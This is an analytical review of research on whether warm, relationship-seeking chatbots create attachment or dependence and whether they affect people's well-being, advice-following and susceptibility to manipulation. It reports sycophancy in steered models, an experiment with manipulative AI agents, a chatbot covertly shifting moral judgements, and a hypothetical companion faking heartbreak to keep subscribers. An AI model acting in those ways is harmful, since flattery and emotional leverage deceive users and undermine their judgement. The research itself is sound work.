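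### Memory made little difference

Kirk and Summerfield had expected relationships to deepen as AI became more personalised. In the trial, an AI that could draw on earlier conversations was no more likeable or engaging than one that could not, and memory had no clear effect on most other measures. Yet 83.6% of people whose AI had memory thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the others. People also perceived warm models as more personalised, even without memory. Warmth may already have made people feel known in the way one would expect memory to.

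*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, not AISI, though one of them, Iason Gabriel, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. They analysed data from 992 people who had talked to an AI about their personal relationships on five consecutive days. People were randomly assigned to an AI that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. Closeness rose from session to session at about the same rate in all three groups.

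Memory may still have affected how much people disclosed. The groups reported equally deep and intimate conversations, but the number of disclosures researchers counted in the messages grew faster with memory. The difference between the average counts, 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personalisation, fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, people shared more without realising it.

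The rise in closeness seems to conflict with the fall in perceived understanding in the month-long trial. Closeness and perceived understanding are different measures, but timing could also explain the discrepancy. Kirk and colleagues asked about understanding once a week, so they would have missed a rise in the first few days.

Neither study disproves the 2025 prediction. Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. A month may also be too short for an AI's knowledge of someone to become hard to replace. The prediction was also partly about AI that carries out tasks for its user, which neither study tested.

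### Is this dependence?

The main evidence for dependence comes from people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated a straight-line trend for each person's liking and another for their separation distress, then grouped people by whether each trend rose or fell. Both rose in a little under half of participants, the most common pattern. Both fell in some people, and in a smaller group liking rose but distress did not. In 23.0% of participants, distress rose while liking fell, which the paper calls "decoupled dependency".

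The paper reports the AI's effect on this pattern as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to have the bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI, or about 4.3 extra cases per 100 people. It was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. For warm AI and emotional topics together, compared with cold AI and political topics, it was 11, or about 9 extra cases per 100.

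"Harm" here only means showing the pattern. Overall, 23.0% of participants showed it, so a gap of 4.3 points implies roughly 25% with relationship-seeking AI and 21% with relationship-avoiding AI. Most participants who showed the pattern would therefore have shown it even with a chatbot that behaved like a tool, which makes "dependency" a doubtful name for it.

The sorting is also crude, because someone whose liking fell by one point counts the same as someone whose liking fell steeply. The statistical model pulls uncertain individual trends towards the average, and average distress was rising, so a person whose answers barely changed could easily count as wanting the AI more. The first version of the paper partly addresses this by comparing the size of the trends instead of their direction. In that comparison, warm AI and emotional topics also widened the gap between wanting and liking.

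In that version, the numbers needed to harm were 20, 28 and 12 instead of 23, 23 and 11, so the estimates depend somewhat on the analysis. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only an increase in risk. The original result for emotional topics had a p-value of 0.037, which would be about 0.074 in a two-sided test, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A single question about sadness is a weak measure of wanting. People can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling driven to book another. The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to the ordinary sense of wanting, and it did rise. But the team measured it only before and after the trial, so they could not compare it with liking from week to week. Users might also stay interested for longer in a more capable model than Llama-3.1-70B, which would reduce the gap between liking and wanting while making attachment stronger.

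Some psychologists doubt that the wider research shows dependence either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They conclude that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring and suffers when separated. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or carrying on despite harm.

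By that standard, the trial provides direct evidence of distress at separation, and its reliance questions provide some evidence that participants turned to the AI with problems. The trial was very unlikely to detect a loss of control, because participants had one short, scheduled conversation a day.

Users' own accounts provide evidence that some people do lose control of their chatbot use. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who could not stop thinking about a chatbot, failed to quit, or became distressed without it. The most common form was escapist role-play, which is very different from talking to a steered Llama model for ten minutes a day. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieved after updates to a companion's personality. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*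 compares the reaction to Replika's removal of sexual role-play to withdrawal, but accepts that this may not be a diagnosable condition.

These accounts are compatible with the trial, because a few people can have serious trouble even when the average shift towards attachment is small. Neither the accounts nor the trial shows how many such people there are. To find out whether warmth causes loss of control, a trial would have to let people use the AI as much as they liked, then check whether those given the warmer version used it more than they had intended.

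## Do these relationships help or harm people, and could they be used to manipulate them?

On average, a month with a relationship-seeking AI seems to do people little lasting good or harm. In the trial, warmer models improved people's mood during conversations but not their emotional or social health. Nobody has yet shown whether the attachment these models create makes people easier to manipulate.

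### Better mood, but no better health

Participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood just before and after each conversation. On a 100-point scale, relationship-seeking AI left them 2.89 points more positive than relationship-avoiding AI did. This benefit shrank by 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking AI. With relationship-avoiding AI, mood fell by 0.04 points per session, too little to distinguish from no change. Kirk and colleagues call the benefit fleeting, which may overstate the decline. At those rates, the gap between the two would have narrowed by about 1.5 points over 20 sessions, so more than half of it probably remained at the end.

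To look for longer-lasting effects, the researchers gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the trial. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. In the first version of the paper, emotional health was 0.02 standard deviations lower with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06), and social health was 0.05 higher (−0.04 to 0.13). A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, so both differences are tiny. The intervals also make a large average effect in either direction unlikely.

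This result counts equally against the hope that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness and the fear that it causes loneliness. But participants talked to the AI for only five to ten minutes a day, and an average effect near zero could hide a few people who got much worse. Participants could press a button to end a conversation and report harm, and they used it only for technical faults. That is reassuring about the trial, but it is weak evidence about people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

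### Did emotional conversations leave people worse off?

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations in the first version of the paper and 0.06 in a later one. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the topics probably caused this difference, although the evidence is not strong (p = 0.037 in the first version). Emotional conversations may have worsened people's emotional health, or policy debates may have improved it.

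Kirk and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities using their single-conversation study. In the first version of the paper, people who debated policy for a month had emotional health 0.16 standard deviations better than people who did so once. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as people who did so once. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations may not harm people directly, but may take up time they could have spent on something better for them.

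I would not put much weight on this reading, for the simple reason that nobody randomised people between the two studies.

People in the longer study had a daily task and regular pay, either of which might have raised their emotional health a little. If so, emotional conversations may have directly harmed them by cancelling out that improvement. Neither study had a group that never talked to an AI, so there is no clean baseline.

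When people who talked to a chatbot for a month are compared with those who talked to one once, the results for the two topics differ by about 0.17 standard deviations. Among the month-long groups alone, the topics differ by only 0.09. Almost half of the contrast therefore seems to come from the single-conversation groups, where the researchers found no significant difference between topics. It is also unclear why arguing about policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's mental health.

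### Following a chatbot's advice

A second AISI trial tested a single, longer conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for practical advice, and whether the model had personal information about the user. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

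By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations about hobbies had also included suggestions. Giving the model personal information raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

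These figures don't measure influence in AISI's sense, because some people might have done the same thing without the chatbot. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would count as following the chatbot's advice if it told them to see one. To find out how much the advice changed what people did, the study would have needed a group with similar problems who got no advice. The comparison with hobbies shows only that people more often report acting on advice about their problems than on advice about their hobbies.

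Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies did (by 0.09 on the study's well-being score). This difference had disappeared by the follow-up (−0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of people had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, and advice did not appear to change that rate. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

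The model's advice was mostly safe. Luettgau and colleagues judged 0.09% of its messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced these before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. Ordinary chatbots may not have such a filter.

### Why outside studies seem to disagree

Other researchers have found both happier users and unhappier ones, and much of the disagreement comes from what they compared. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) gave people three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on randomly assigned topics. These people were happier afterwards than people who wrote journal entries on the same topics, especially when the topic was something like guilt or depression. This fits the mood results in the month-long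 trial. It doesn't conflict with the advice study, because talking to a chatbot about guilt can leave someone happier than writing about it would, but less happy than talking to a chatbot about gardening.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran their own four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. They found no significant effect of either on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

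That last finding is a correlation, and so is the main result of *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed more than 1,100 users of Character.AI. It found lower well-being among those who used it for companionship, particularly heavy users with little human support. People with small social networks were also more likely to use it this way, so loneliness probably explains at least part of the link.

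The trials suggest that a modest amount of warm conversation is unlikely to affect the average person's well-being much. They can't rule out harm from heavy use, because none of them randomly assigned people to it. The correlations can't show whether heavy use causes harm, because causation could run in both directions.

### AI came to seem more like a friend

Relationship-seeking AI had a clearer effect on people's beliefs about AI than on their well-being. In the month-long trial, participants rated their AI on a 100-point scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". Relationship-seeking AI moved ratings 14.48 points towards "friend", one of the largest effects in the trial, although people on average still saw the AI as a tool. Emotional topics added 5.72 points and memory added 2.98. These views formed within the first week and changed little afterwards.

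After a month with a relationship-seeking AI, people rated AI assistants in general 11.01 points higher on how conscious they seem and 4.93 points higher on whether they are actually conscious. The second measure averaged several questions, including whether AI assistants feel upset when someone insults them. Most participants remained sceptical. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking AI only once showed no such change a month later.

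All participants had talked to versions of the same model, and the warmer versions gave them no good new evidence about whether AI is conscious, so their beliefs seem to have changed because of how the AI talked. The effect on beliefs about AI in general may be smaller than it looks, because people who had just spent a month with one chatbot may have been thinking of it when they answered.

### How attachment could become leverage

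*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their scrutiny by deceiving them. On this definition, a companion that claims to be heartbroken so that its user will renew a subscription would be manipulating them, assuming it does not feel heartbreak.

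In its December 2026 overview, the AI Security Institute argues that attachment gives an AI, or whoever operates it, emotional leverage over a person and keeps that person coming back. Someone who would be sad to lose an AI companion may find it harder to refuse its requests, and each visit gives it another chance to make them. According to Time, Google DeepMind researchers similarly warned in October 2025 that lonely people may be more open to manipulation by AI designed to make them dependent. They also acknowledged that there were no rigorous long-term studies of AI companionship.

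There is good evidence for parts of this argument. The AI Security Institute reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to neutral or manipulative AI agents. Those with manipulative agents moved towards harmful financial and emotional choices more often.

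In the month-long trial, participants were comfortable telling the AI personal things, which could show an operator where they are vulnerable. Relationship-seeking AI also made them more inclined to seek AI companionship later. The change in their beliefs about AI consciousness could also make them easier to manipulate, since a plea not to be abandoned probably works better on someone who thinks an AI can suffer.

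### Flattery is not the same as control

Warmth also comes with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In automated tests of Kirk and colleagues' steered model, the sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants only used versions between λ = −1 and λ = 1, so the difference they encountered was probably smaller.

Sycophancy can do harm by itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. Yet participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

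User ratings may therefore not reveal the problem. The Decoder reports similar evidence from an Anthropic study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", in which an AI may undermine a user's judgement or control, and found that affected users at first rated these conversations positively.

An AI that agrees with everything its user thinks is unlikely to change their mind. It can make them surer of a view they already hold, but that is different from getting them to buy something or vote for someone. The worry about manipulation must therefore be that flattery earns trust, which the AI or its operator later uses to get something else. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. However, this was an exploratory analysis done after the fact,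 and their overall measure of sycophancy had no clear link with following advice.

### Are attached people easier to manipulate?

None of these studies shows that attachment makes people easier to manipulate, and *Brief chatbot interactions* suggests that influence doesn't require attachment.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and other scenarios with a control chatbot. Only the first chatbot shifted their judgements in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The sample is small, but greater liking for the chatbot doesn't explain the shift.

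People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Akbulut and colleagues give another reason to doubt AI's influence, citing an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

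These experiments used brief conversations, so they don't show how someone would respond to a companion they had talked to for several months. Attachment might make people less critical, but it might also make them quicker to notice and resent a companion that suddenly starts selling things, as they would with a friend.

The month-long trial collected data that could help settle this. Each week, participants talked with their AI about moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they were willing to continue with the study. The researchers assigned the AI's warmth at random, so they could test whether warmer versions changed people's judgements, donations or willingness to continue more than colder ones, and whether the difference grew over four weeks. They registered the analysis in advance but left the results for a separate paper, which they do not appear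 to have published by early December 2026.

Even if warmer models proved more persuasive, attachment might not be the cause. Steering also changes how much a model flatters users and how engaging its style is, and either could explain the result. Comparing attached participants with unattached ones wouldn't solve the problem, because people who attach easily may also be easier to persuade. An effect that appeared only after several weeks, as attachment grew, would be better evidence that attachment was responsible.
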